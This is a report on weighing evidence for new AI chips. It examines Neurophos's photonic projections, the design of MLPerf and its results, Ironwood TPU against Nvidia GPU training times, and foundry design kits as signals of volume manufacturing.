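A speed-up claim has all these problems, and the company also chooses the task and the competing hardware. Lightelligence, a photonics start-up built on research at MIT, claimed that its Pace processor was 117 times as fast as Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. The task was the Ising model, a problem from the physics of magnets. TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* explains that the company chose this task because it doesn't need the extensive software that AI inference does. But the company's main target was AI, including image and language processing, and the result provides very little evidence of how Pace would perform on those tasks.

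The timing can also be selective. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that tests of reprogrammable chips often time only the calculation and leave out moving data to the chip and back. Per-chip comparisons can also mislead because chips differ in size. Golden and colleagues put the peak speed of Cerebras's CS-3 at roughly a hundred times that of current Nvidia GPUs, but warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The CS-3's chip is a whole wafer. Comparing complete systems by speed per dollar or per watt would be fairer, though a company that hasn't yet built one can only estimate these figures.

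### Neurophos

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, announced $110 million in new funding in January 2026 and said that its planned Tulkas T100 chip would perform 470 petaFLOPS (470,000 trillion operations a second) on 4-bit numbers while drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that this would be about ten times the speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPU at similar power.

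The chip is meant to project light onto a metasurface, a layer of tiny modulators that each represent one weight and alter the light accordingly. Patrick Bowen, the chief executive, says the modulators in standard silicon photonics are about 2 millimetres long, too large to compete with digital chips. Neurophos says its own are 10,000 times smaller, which lets it fit an array of about 1,000 by 1,000 into 25 square millimetres and run it at 56 GHz. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* reports that earlier photonic start-ups had arrays of around 64 by 64, and argues that photonics offers little gain without the larger scale. The converter arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion, so the approach makes sense in principle.

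Most of the figures are projections:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Micron-scale modulators and key parts of the optical core | Made in silicon and demonstrated, according to the company |
| More than 300 trillion operations per watt | Attributed to early tests, with no public account of what the power figure included |
| Full array running a neural network at 56 GHz | No public measurement |
| 470 petaFLOPS at 1 to 2 kilowatts | Projection |
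| 768 gigabytes of HBM at 20 terabytes a second | Design target |
| Volume production in mid-2028 | Plan, with thousands of chips at first |

The second row comes from SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026). It is the only performance figure in the table that anyone describes as a test result, but it may not come from a complete chip. In the same month, TechCrunch's *From invisibility cloaks to AI chips* gave a different specification for the planned product, 235 petaOPS at 675 watts, or 348 trillion operations per watt. The figure of "more than 300" could therefore be the design target, or a measurement of the optical core extrapolated to the rest of the chip.

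Accounts of the test chip also differ. Briefly's *Neurophos bets on optical transistors to bend Moore's Law*, a summary of an article in The Register, said Neurophos made its first silicon in May 2025 on a standard manufacturing process. Jacobs wrote that the company was still building a proof-of-concept chip to check its claims about power and density, while TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* reported that engineers were already testing one. *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026) said potential customers would get hardware to evaluate in 2026.

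Later news contains no performance results. Neurophos' *Optical Test Engineer* (2026) is a July job advertisement for an engineer to measure single devices and whole wafers and to collect statistics on yield, the share of devices that come out usable. A company needs these statistics before production, but they do not measure how well the hardware runs a model. In September, Neurophos (2026) announced that it had quadrupled its staff that year, appointed a new chief technology officer and planned to open a small production site in Austin before the end of 2026. These steps are some evidence of progress towards manufacturing, though a company could take most of them with funding alone.

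The published figures imply that one 1,024 by 1,024 array at 56 GHz performs about 117 petaOPS. The headline figure of 470 petaOPS is four times this and TechCrunch's 235 is twice this, so Neurophos must be counting several arrays or several streams of light through one array. Either might work, but the headline figure then depends on more than the array the company describes.

Claimed performance can depend heavily on numerical precision. Neurophos rates its planned eight-chip server at 2,000 petaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers but only 1.6 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, according to xpu.pub. At 16 bits, the whole server would be slower than a single GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack. This doesn't rule the chip out, because many language models run acceptably with mostly 4-bit weights. But the comparison with GPUs holds only for the parts of a model that still work acceptably after such rounding.

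The readout is harder to judge. If each result adds up 1,024 products, 470 petaFLOPS requires about 230 trillion readouts a second. At the *Case Study*'s 50 femtojoules per conversion step, these would take about 180 watts with 4-bit converters and 2,900 watts with 8-bit ones. Only the 4-bit converters fit within 1 to 2 kilowatts, and converters at 56 GHz would probably need more energy per step than the slower ones behind the 50-femtojoule estimate. But the sum of a thousand 4-bit products can take far more than 16 values, so a 4-bit readout discards much of the answer. Neurophos could show whether a language model still works well despite this loss by running one.

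Memory bandwidth limits the chip to certain jobs. Peddie, in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, gives the planned bandwidth as 20 terabytes a second. At its claimed peak, the chip would perform 23,500 operations for every byte it reads. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, which together need four operations per token, so the chip would have to use each weight for about 5,900 tokens to reach that peak, compared with about 300 for Google's Ironwood. Prefill can supply 5,900 tokens if prompts are long or numerous. In decode for a single user, the chip would reach less than 0.02% of its peak. Neurophos seems to recognise this, since it plans to start with prefill and Bowen envisions its racks working beside Nvidia's. But the company has also called the chip a "drop-in replacement" for GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with that plan.

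### Comparing a future chip with today's GPUs

In January 2026 the claimed advantage varied with the GPU used for comparison. Against the B200, which TechCrunch lists at 9 petaOPS and 1,000 watts, the 235-petaOPS version would be 26 times as fast and 39 times as efficient. Bowen claimed a 50-fold lead over Blackwell in both speed and efficiency. Silicon Catalyst (2026), a start-up incubator that has invested in Neurophos, used the present tense in a press release, saying that the technology "delivers up to 100x the performance and energy efficiency of current leading chips". In a July job advertisement, Neurophos used the future tense for the hundredfold efficiency gain.

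The T100 will compete with the GPUs on sale in mid-2028, and none of these comparisons includes them. If the T100 is ten times as fast as Rubin was in January 2026, and Nvidia's GPUs double in speed every year, its lead will have shrunk to 1.8-fold by mid-2028, because Nvidia's GPUs will have become 2^2.5 = 5.7 times as fast. If the T100 is also a year late, it will be slightly slower than the GPUs then on sale. At the 1.6-fold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured over the past decade, the lead in mid-2028 would be about threefold. Doubling may be closer to the recent pace for 4-bit peak speed, since Jacobs's ratio implies that Rubin is about five times as fast as the B200, which preceded it by about two years.

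Bowen told TechCrunch that TSMC's manufacturing processes improve energy efficiency by only about 15% every couple of years, and that a 50-fold lead would leave "massive advantages" in 2028 even after Nvidia's improvements in architecture. A lead of that size could survive several years of doubling. But the 50-fold figure compares one chip's projected peak with another's rated peak, and under the illustrative energy budget above, improving multiplication alone can make the whole system at most 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the lead could therefore disappear when the chip goes into a server, even without any improvement by Nvidia.

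### Stronger evidence

An early performance claim is stronger evidence if it rests on measurements of a real chip, and stronger still if that chip is close in size to the product. Enlightra, a start-up that makes lasers for photonic chips, took part in a prototype that reached over 100 trillion operations per watt, according to TechInsights' *Enlightra Team Demos Photonic AI Engine*. The prototype had a 9 by 4 array and drew 17 milliwatts. The result is real, but it covers only 36 multiplications at a time. A product would need thousands of times as many, which would bring more losses and calibration.

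Companies should measure power at the wall socket, so that the figure includes the host, memory, lasers, fans and power supply. They must also report accuracy, because an analogue chip can save energy by computing less precisely. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* asks developers of such chips to report accuracy with noise included, how they calibrated the chip, the overhead of the converters and how much of the model ran on the chip. If the chip needs a larger model to regain lost accuracy, the comparison should include the extra computation. Testing a well-known model makes the results easier to check, because others know how well it performs on a GPU.

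A photonic chip from MIT meets several of these conditions. Saumil Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built a complete small neural network in which the signal stays as light until the final readout. They measured more than 96% accuracy during training tests, as MIT News reported in December 2024, when the peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature Photonics*. But the chip holds only 132 model parameters, according to slides by Bandyopadhyay (2022), so it supports a claim about the principle and hardly any about language models. Lightmatter, an American photonics company, came closer to meeting all the conditions with a 2025 paper in *Nature* that gave accuracy on standard networks and the processor's electrical power, 78 watts for 65.5 trillion operations a second. That is less than one trillion operations a second per watt, hundreds of times below Neurophos's projections, though at higher precision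 than Neurophos plans.

Peer review takes time, and reviewers rarely run the hardware themselves. The MIT slides cited a public preprint in October 2022, more than two years before the journal published the work. Anyone who read the preprint then would have had nearly the same evidence that much earlier.

Unlike reviewers, outside testbeds can check a company's claims on its hardware. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois lets researchers apply for time on machines from companies such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. The testers choose the models and can publish bad results, so a company with a weak chip risks more by taking part than one with a strong chip. Testbeds still depend on the supplier's tools, and Golden and colleagues found that suppliers define measures such as utilisation differently and that some report no figure. Delivering a machine to a testbed also doesn't show that it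 performs well. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich received a photonic machine from the German company Q.ANT in 2025. In November 2026, after Q.ANT had shown a newer chip working beside an AMD GPU, Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ* noted that independent tests had not yet confirmed any advantage in speed or energy.

### The case for announcing early

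Companies have good reasons to publish projections. A start-up can't measure a full-size chip until it has paid to make one, and investors need an estimate of the chip's performance before they fund it. Data-centre operators also need early estimates because they plan power and buildings years ahead, and publicity helps with recruiting engineers. Investors may also have seen more than the public has. Michael Stewart of M12, Microsoft's venture fund, said that Neurophos had moved from a working proof of concept to a plan with "a timeline we can underwrite and believe in". M12 benefits financially if others believe this too, but it has also risked its own money.

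Precise early claims are also useful because outsiders can check them later. A pledge of "470 petaFLOPS at 1 to 2 kilowatts by mid-2028" can turn out to be wrong, so a company that gives such figures has a little more to lose than one that promises a revolution. But companies with weak chips have the same reasons to make announcements as companies with strong ones, so the likelihood ratio of an announcement alone is close to 1, however large the number in it.

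Neurophos may face a better test in 2027, when it plans a pilot with Terakraft, a Norwegian data-centre operator. The company gave that date in 2025, according to TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU*, and still gave it in January 2026. The pilot would be most informative if Terakraft published the energy used at the wall to process prompts with a well-known model, along with the model's accuracy.

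## Independent benchmarks

When chipmakers all run the same test, none of them can choose the task, the measure and the rival GPU to favour its own chip. The best-known shared test of AI hardware is MLPerf, which began in 2018. It is run by MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 130 members, including Nvidia and Google. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers requests. MLCommons publishes results for each about twice a year.

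### How MLPerf works

Each training benchmark specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, and the score is the time taken to reach the target. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trains on a public collection of web text until its average error in predicting text (the log perplexity) falls to 5.6, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. A chip that computes less precisely may finish each training step sooner, but if the model learns less from each step, it needs more steps to reach the target, and the score includes the time for those extra steps.

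Training time also varies by chance, so submitters repeat the run a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the results still vary by very roughly 5% either way, or 2.5% for image models.

In the inference benchmarks, the model is already trained, and the submitter must keep its accuracy close to that of a reference version. In the "offline" scenario, all requests are available at once, and the score is the total output per second. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random moments, and the score is the highest rate the system can handle while answering nearly all users within set time limits. For Llama 2 70B, the limits are 2 seconds to the first token, which depends mostly on prefill, and 0.2 seconds for each later token, which depends on decode. A stricter "interactive" version allows 0.45 and 0.04 seconds, or at least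 25 tokens a second per user.

A system that meets the latency limits gets no extra credit for being faster. This puts wafer-scale chips and others designed for very fast decode at a disadvantage, because their strength is speed for a few users.

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses the same model, so differences in results come from the hardware and its software. The open division allows a different model or retraining, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise used it in June 2026 to change how Llama 3.1 405B was trained. The company reports in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) that training first took 475 minutes on one rack of Nvidia GPUs. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the model learns in small steps, cut this to 158 minutes, and also reducing the number of examples per step cut it to 50. The type of rack stayed the same, so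 a fast time in the open division is weak evidence of a fast chip.

Results also carry an availability label. Customers can buy or rent every part of an "available" system. A "preview" system must qualify as available by the next round. A third category covers experimental and internal hardware, including laboratory prototypes.

### Who runs the tests and who checks them

Chipmakers and their partners run the MLPerf tests themselves, on machines they have tuned. Before publication, the other submitters review their code and logs. Many of these reviewers are competitors with the skill to find errors and a reason to look for them, so a false result is hard to get past them. MLCommons also changes or invalidates published results if problems emerge later, and keeps a public log of the changes. MLPerf's rules and checking are therefore independent, but the companies still choose what to enter.

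AMD's entries in MLPerf Inference v6.0, published on 1 April 2026, show how much the choice of tests matters. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) pointed out that AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the large reasoning model on which Nvidia posted its strongest numbers. AMD also publicised a result from after the deadline, which MLCommons had not verified, that put its chip at 108% of the speed of Nvidia's B200.

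Readers can at least see a gap like this because the list of benchmarks is public, whereas they can't tell when a company runs 20 tests of its own and announces only one. AMD said it intended to submit DeepSeek results later, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a cluster of 512 AMD GPUs came first on that model in September 2026. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's result was partly due to its larger cluster. Still, AMD's absence in April was poor evidence of what its chips could do five months later.

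Results from users other than the chip's designer are especially useful. In its statement for MLCommons, AMD wrote that ten of its partners entered the June 2026 training round with AMD hardware, and that their times on two language models came within 6% of AMD's own. The times would not have been so close if the hardware performed well only when AMD's engineers ran it.

### TPUs and GPUs on DeepSeek-V3

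The November 2026 MLPerf training round, version 6.1, allows an unusually direct comparison between a near alternative and Nvidia's GPUs. One of its benchmarks is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that all the June entries for this benchmark used Nvidia's chips. Google's own June entry ran on Nvidia hardware. In November Google entered Ironwood, its current TPU.

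The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the main times, taking the TPU times from submitters' statements released by MLCommons and most of the GPU times from Nvidia's technical account. Google (2026) also gives the time for its largest TPU cluster. The table adds a November result from the cloud company CoreWeave for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, and CoreWeave's June results for the GB300, the most advanced version of the previous generation. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the minutes, a rough measure of the hardware time the job used.

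| Chip | Round | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood TPU | November | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Ironwood TPU | November | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Ironwood TPU | November | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |
| GB300 | November | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| GB300 | November | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| GB300 | November | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| GB300 | June | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,346 |
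| GB300 | June | 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,657 |
| GB300 | June | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,548 |
| Rubin | November | 256 | 17.65 | 4,518 |
| Rubin | November | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |

Google's smallest TPU cluster used about 25% more chip-minutes than 1,024 GB300s. At the largest cluster sizes, the two differed by only 1.5%, well within the normal variation between runs. Rubin used about half as many chip-minutes as the GB300 at the same cluster size.

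The 25% probably overstates the TPU's disadvantage, because its smallest cluster had twice as many chips. Chip-minutes tend to rise with cluster size because the chips spend more time exchanging results, and because large clusters usually process more examples per step, so the model needs more examples in total. Google advertised a scaling efficiency of 96%, which matches the table for the step from 2,048 to 4,096 TPUs (10,301 / 10,732). From 2,048 to 8,192, it is only 74%. The efficiency of Nvidia's GB300 was lower, at 58%, but over a larger increase, from 1,024 to 10,240 chips.

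The June results allow a comparison between clusters of equal size, if the benchmark didn't change between the rounds. Ironwood in November used 9%, 15% and 16% fewer chip-minutes than the GB300 had in June. But this comparison favors Ironwood, because GB300 users had five more months to improve their software after June. In November Nvidia's cluster of 10,240 chips used fewer chip-minutes than CoreWeave's cluster of 8,192 had in June. The two chips therefore seem close on this job, and the data don't show which is ahead. The headline of Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, said that Google was keeping pace. That is fair if the comparison is with the GB300 but not if it is with Rubin, although the Rubin results in the table stop at 1,024 GPUs and larger clusters may be less efficient.

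Google's other TPU result is harder to interpret. It comes from a new reinforcement learning benchmark, in which the model Qwen3.5-397B attempts coding tasks and learns from its results. The run took 18.02 minutes on 640 TPUs, or 11,533 chip-minutes. CoreWeave's run on 256 GB200s, an earlier Blackwell version, took 22.78 minutes, or 5,832 chip-minutes. The TPU run used about twice as many chip-minutes, but this may overstate the difference between the chips. A run on 1,024 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs used 10,691 chip-minutes, so the job seems to scale badly on any hardware. The TPU run also reached 76.5% accuracy against a target of 69%, so it may have trained for longer than necessary.

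Google's four TPU results cover two of the round's seven benchmarks, whereas Nvidia entered all seven. Google's results also come from very short runs. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the original model on older Nvidia chips. A benchmark run that ends within minutes can't show how often chips fail over several weeks, or how well the system recovers. This limitation hardly matters for Google's TPU, which has already reached level 4 (training a frontier model), but a newcomer with a good time on this benchmark would still be far from level 4.

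### Cost and power

Chip-minutes count one TPU and one Rubin GPU as equal, though they differ in price, size and power consumption. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* explains that converting the figures to money requires either the rental rate or the purchase price plus the cost of networking, electricity and idle time. The benchmark provides none of these, but it gives break-even points. At the smallest sizes above, Ironwood is cheaper than a GB300 if its hourly cost is less than 80% of the GB300's. Rubin is cheaper than the GB300 if its hourly cost is less than 1.94 times the GB300's. Google sets the price of TPUs and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, so a slightly slower TPU could easily be cheaper for Google itself.

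MLPerf lets submitters add power measurements, but the DeepSeek-V3 comparisons above have none. Chip-minutes can be a misleading substitute for energy, as an example from June shows. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, adapted Llama 2 70B on equal numbers of two related Nvidia chips and described the results in a statement for MLCommons. The GH200 needed 30–35% more chip-minutes than the H200. But it drew about 510 watts instead of 700, so it used 2–5% less energy for the same job.

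### Nvidia's gains from one generation to the next

MLPerf also helps estimate how fast the incumbent is improving. Across the seven training benchmarks, Rubin delivered 1.4 to 2 times the per-GPU performance of GB300, according to NVIDIA (2026). The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V3 and smallest on a recommendation model and the reinforcement learning test.

These gains are smaller than the growth in peak speed. Rubin's 4-bit peak is about five times that of the B200, but CoreWeave found Rubin only 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 as the GB200, which contains B200 chips. A start-up planning a chip with ten times Rubin's peak speed should expect a similar loss when the chip runs a real model. It also has to beat both Nvidia's next GPU and the Nvidia chips customers already own, because part of Nvidia's progress comes from new software that speeds up existing chips.

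Rubin also uses more power. Hardwareluxx gives its consumption as 2,300 watts, against 1,400 for the GB300. At twice the performance, Rubin would deliver about 1.2 times as much per watt, and at 1.4 times the performance, about 15% less. These are rough estimates because they use chip ratings and leave out the rest of the rack. The gains are larger in inference, where Nvidia reports 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's performance in the September round, which would be 1.5 to 2.3 times as much per watt. A challenger that promises lower energy use may therefore have more time than the speed gains alone suggest, at least in training.

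### Good results without success, and success without results

Untether AI, a Canadian start-up, made digital chips that placed small processors right beside blocks of on-chip memory, so that data travelled very short distances. MLCommons listed two of its cards, one on sale and one in preview, in the August 2024 round of its MLPerf inference benchmark, which had 22 submitters. The cards led on energy efficiency. Despite these results, Untether AI closed in June 2025, and AMD hired much of its engineering team.

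The result was genuine, but it was for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015. Untether's design works best when a model fits in the memory of a single chip, as ResNet-50 does with about 25 million weights. Most of the money in 2025 was going into language models thousands of times as large, so the result did not show that the card would be useful to a buyer.

Other chip makers have also had disappointing sales after good benchmark results. Graphcore, a British start-up, published competitive training results in 2021, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024 after years of weak sales. Intel's Gaudi 2 was the only real alternative to Nvidia's chips in the first MLPerf results for training GPT-3, in 2023. A year later, Intel said that sales of the Gaudi line would miss their target. These cases don't show exactly how often chips that fail commercially get good MLPerf results,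 but they show that it happens often enough to keep the likelihood ratio of a good result modest.

Absence from MLPerf is very weak evidence that a chip isn't competitive. The only accelerators in MLPerf Inference v6.0 came from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to taekim. Cerebras, which has won very large contracts, was absent. So were the chips of Google (including Ironwood), Amazon and Huawei, which together made up about a third of the major designers' shipments in the next quarter.

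Google's record also shows that MLPerf can give little warning of a competitive chip, although it gave plenty in 2019 to anyone who took the result seriously. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) reported Google's claim that its third-generation TPUs had trained two of the models more than 84% faster than any system that customers could install on their own premises. That was years before other frontier developers rented TPUs on a large scale, but Google itself had been using them since 2015. Google entered the generation before Ironwood in the April 2025 inference round, then skipped the next two inference rounds. It had been renting out Ironwood for about a year by the time the chip appeared in a training round in November 2026, so MLPerf was a lagging indicator for Ironwood.

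Far alternatives have hardly appeared in these rounds. Reports by HardverFokusz.hu and Hardwareluxx on Inference v6.1, the September 2026 round, mention GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and Intel's Xeon processor, but no photonic, analogue or neuromorphic chips. Although neither report lists every entrant, such a chip would have been unusual enough that they would probably have mentioned it.

A first entry of that kind would be more informative than another good result from a digital chip, provided it was in the closed division and on a language model. It would require a physical chip, working software and acceptable accuracy, and rivals would have checked all three, so it would establish level 1, demonstration, more firmly than any company announcement. An "available" label would also mean that customers could buy the system, though not that anyone had.

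### Tests closer to real use

MLCommons designed MLPerf Endpoints to measure what users of a service experience, and published the first results in November 2026. The benchmark sends a system the kind of requests that AI agents generate when they write code or do office tasks, and checks that the agents still complete their work correctly. It records the speed for each user as well as total output, so its results show an advantage of fast chips that older tests don't capture.

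In one provisional result, Rubin delivered more than ten times as much output per watt as the GB300 at the same response speed, according to Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. The model was Kimi K3, a large open model. The notes to the result make it possible to check the ratio:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
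| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio of about 11 in the last row depends heavily on the rule that each user must get at least 50 tokens a second. The GB300 system handled only one request per GPU to meet it, while Rubin handled 32. At a lower required speed, the GB300 could have served larger batches, and the gap would probably have been smaller. The GB300 run was also 12% faster than the rule required, so a run closer to the limit might have produced more output. A tenth of Rubin's users waited at least 4.7 seconds for the first token, twice the GB300 figure.

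Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is at most twofold in training, two to four times in ordinary inference and elevenfold per watt in the Endpoints test. Nvidia has claimed a 67-fold increase in output for agents, according to Hardwareluxx. A challenger's chip can therefore look close to Nvidia's or far behind, depending on which figure is used. Nvidia also took a leading part in defining Endpoints, The Decoder reported. Agents do need fast responses, so this doesn't make the test wrong, but a company that helps choose a test can prepare for it early.

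Endpoints still relies on companies to enter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reduces this dependence with InferenceX, which it launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. The firm runs open-source tests every night on machines it has access to, beginning with GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so the results keep up with new software, while MLPerf's are up to six months old. InferenceX plots total output against speed per user and adds the firm's own estimates of the cost per million tokens. Chipmakers help tune the code, but in public. The main limitation is that SemiAnalysis can't test a chip that nobody will lend or rent to it. Its cost figures also depend on assumptions about prices that large buyers negotiate in private. Koparkar says that Rubin leads on AgentX, the firm's separate benchmark for agents.

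Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services, needs even less cooperation for its best-known measurements. It sends the same prompts to many online services several times a day and records the wait for the first token, the tokens per second after that, and the price. Anyone with an account can do this, so a provider can't easily stay out. In May 2025 it measured about 2,500 tokens a second for a single user running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras's hardware, roughly two and a half times the best figure for Nvidia's Blackwell. Cerebras had not entered MLPerf, but outsiders could still confirm its main claim of very fast decode.

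Speed tests of a live service are good evidence of its speed but poor evidence of its cost, because they don't show how many chips are behind it, how much power they use or how many other customers they are serving at the time. A provider could reach a high speed by devoting several wafers to a few users and selling the service at a loss. It could also give priority to requests that look like tests, or serve a less precise version of the model, which a speed test alone wouldn't reveal.

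### Reasons for staying out

A company can have good reasons not to enter MLPerf. Preparing a model takes skilled engineers weeks or months, and a start-up with one large customer may be better off spending that time on the customer's own model. A chip's main strengths may not raise its score, which is a fair complaint from Cerebras. An analogue chip may need a model retrained to tolerate its noise, which would exclude it from the closed division. Large buyers also run their own tests, so Google could win Anthropic as a TPU customer without any public result.

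The bad reasons for staying out of MLPerf are that the chip would lose, that its software can't run the models, or that the company can't build a large enough machine. Outsiders can't tell these from the good reasons by a company's absence alone, and the company can say "we focus on our customers" in either case. Other evidence can help. Cerebras, for example, stayed out of MLPerf but sold a service that anyone could time. A company with no benchmark entry, no public service and no machine in an outside laboratory has avoided every test it doesn't control, which is much more worrying than a missing MLPerf result alone.

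Cost is also a weaker excuse for not submitting results than it used to be. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026) describes GPT-OSS 20B, a training benchmark that MLCommons designed for organisations with limited resources and that runs on a single machine with eight GPUs. In 2025, MLCommons added a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to its inference suite. A company that says its photonic or analogue chip already runs language models could enter a model of that size in the open division, under the category for experimental hardware. If it repeats the claim for a year or two without entering, and nobody else can test the chip, the chip most likely runs such models badly or not at all.

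## Foundry process design kits and volume manufacturing

Most companies that design AI chips pay a foundry such as TSMC to make them. Good test results from a few prototypes don't show that any foundry can make thousands. Before designers can send a foundry a layout, they need its process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes one manufacturing process. Some alternatives that differ greatly from current AI hardware need devices that ordinary kits don't contain, so a new kit that includes them can be an early sign that a foundry expects to make them in volume.

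### What a kit contains

The design rules in a PDK set geometric limits, such as the smallest gap between two waveguides (strips of silicon that carry light). Device models predict how each component behaves, so designers can simulate a circuit before paying to have it made. For an optical modulator, the model gives the loss, the speed, how strongly it responds to voltage and, ideally, how much these vary from chip to chip. A library of reusable cells provides finished layouts of common components. Checking scripts test whether the whole layout obeys the rules and matches the intended circuit.

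Foundries usually number the versions of a kit. Version 0.1 consists mostly of targets and simulations. By 0.5, some models are based on measurements of test wafers, and early customers can start designing. At 1.0, the foundry commits to keeping the process within the published limits. Intel released version 1.0 for its 18A process in July 2024 and launched the first laptop chips made on it about 18 months later. A year after releasing the kit, Intel still had no significant outside customer for its foundry processes, so even a finished kit from a major manufacturer doesn't guarantee orders.

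Small teams get their first chips through shared wafer runs, in which a foundry puts designs from many teams on one set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's layers. A mask set can cost millions of dollars for an advanced process. If a run costs $1 million and 40 teams split it equally, each pays $25,000 and gets a few dozen chips some months later. That is enough for a demonstration (level 1), but not for a product. The price of a place on the run doesn't depend on the quality of the design, so a start-up's announcement that a commercial foundry has made its first chip is little evidence that the design is good.

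### Why a kit is a costly signal

To write reliable device models, a foundry has to make test wafers, measure devices across many wafers and at different temperatures, and repeat this after each process change. It then has to keep the process stable, because a later improvement could break its customers' designs. The foundry recovers the cost of this work only if customers order wafers, so it has good reason not to start if it expects few orders.

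However, the foundry's signal reflects demand for the devices in the kit, and that demand may have nothing to do with the start-up that hopes to build a computer from them. Public money also weakens the signal, because a subsidised research line can publish a kit without expecting any volume production. Commercial foundries receive subsidies too. In October 2026, the US government agreed to redirect $955 million of incentives to investments at two American sites of GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, partly to speed up its work on silicon photonics (GlobalFoundries, 2026).

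News reports often treat any contact with a foundry as a step into production, but four quite different stages lie behind such reports:

| Stage | What the foundry has done | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Research PDK | Measured devices on a few wafers | Whether the next run will give the same devices |
| Production PDK | Fixed the process and promised limits for each device | Whether a large chip built from them works often enough to sell |
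| Qualified process with yield data | Passed reliability tests and counted working chips over many wafers | Whether anyone wants the chips |
| Reserved wafer and packaging capacity | Set aside machines for a customer, usually against a deposit or binding order | Whether the customer's product succeeds |

Chip companies have to reserve packaging capacity separately from wafer capacity. A processor with HBM usually sits on an interposer, a silicon base that connects it to the memory. TSMC signed a $2 billion agreement with GlobalFoundries in October 2026 for a supply of interposers, but volume production will only start to ramp up in the first half of 2028. A photonic start-up that plans to use HBM, as Neurophos does, will have to compete with GPU makers for this kind of packaging even if its photonic wafers are ready.

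### What foundries offer for each far alternative

Silicon photonics is the most mature alternative. GlobalFoundries and Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, both have production design kits, while research centres such as Belgium's imec and America's AIM Photonics offer kits and shared manufacturing runs. These kits include designs for waveguides, modulators and light detectors, which a photonic computer also needs. When GlobalFoundries launched its current photonic process in 2022, it named Lightmatter as a customer. Lightmatter was then developing a photonic computer but has since moved mainly into optical links. According to Jacobs, Neurophos says that standard foundry processes can make its modulators. But a standard kit has no models for a metasurface, so Neurophos would have to take the measurements for those models itself or persuade a foundry to take them.

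Thin-film lithium niobate is a crystal layer whose optical properties change quickly with voltage, so it suits fast, low-loss modulators. Design kits for it exist, but they come from small suppliers such as CCRAFT, a spin-off of the Swiss research centre CSEM. Q.ANT, a German company that builds photonic processors from this material, set up its own pilot line at a research institute in Stuttgart in 2025. This shows that Q.ANT is committed, but not that an independent foundry expects demand.

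Resistive memory stores a bit as high or low electrical resistance, and magnetic memory stores it as the direction of a tiny magnet. TSMC offers both as additions to ordinary digital processes, and carmakers' suppliers use them to hold program code. A cell storing one bit of code needs only two ranges of resistance that don't overlap. A 4-bit analogue weight needs 16, so a drift too small to corrupt a stored bit could move the weight by several steps. A production kit for digital memory is therefore weak evidence for analogue computing. The French laboratory CEA-Leti has offered shared runs with resistive memory since 2018, partly for research on brain-like chips, but in eight years no chip of this kind is known to have reached level 3 (serving frontier models at scale).

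No foundry is known to sell a kit specifically for thermodynamic computing, and the leading designs may not need one. Extropic uses ordinary transistors to build circuits that produce random outputs. Most neuromorphic chips, including Intel's Loihi 2, are digital. Some analogue in-memory designs, including those of the American start-ups EnCharge AI and Mythic, also avoid new devices. EnCharge AI computes with capacitors made from a normal chip's metal wiring, and Mythic stores weights in flash memory that foundries already offered for other uses.

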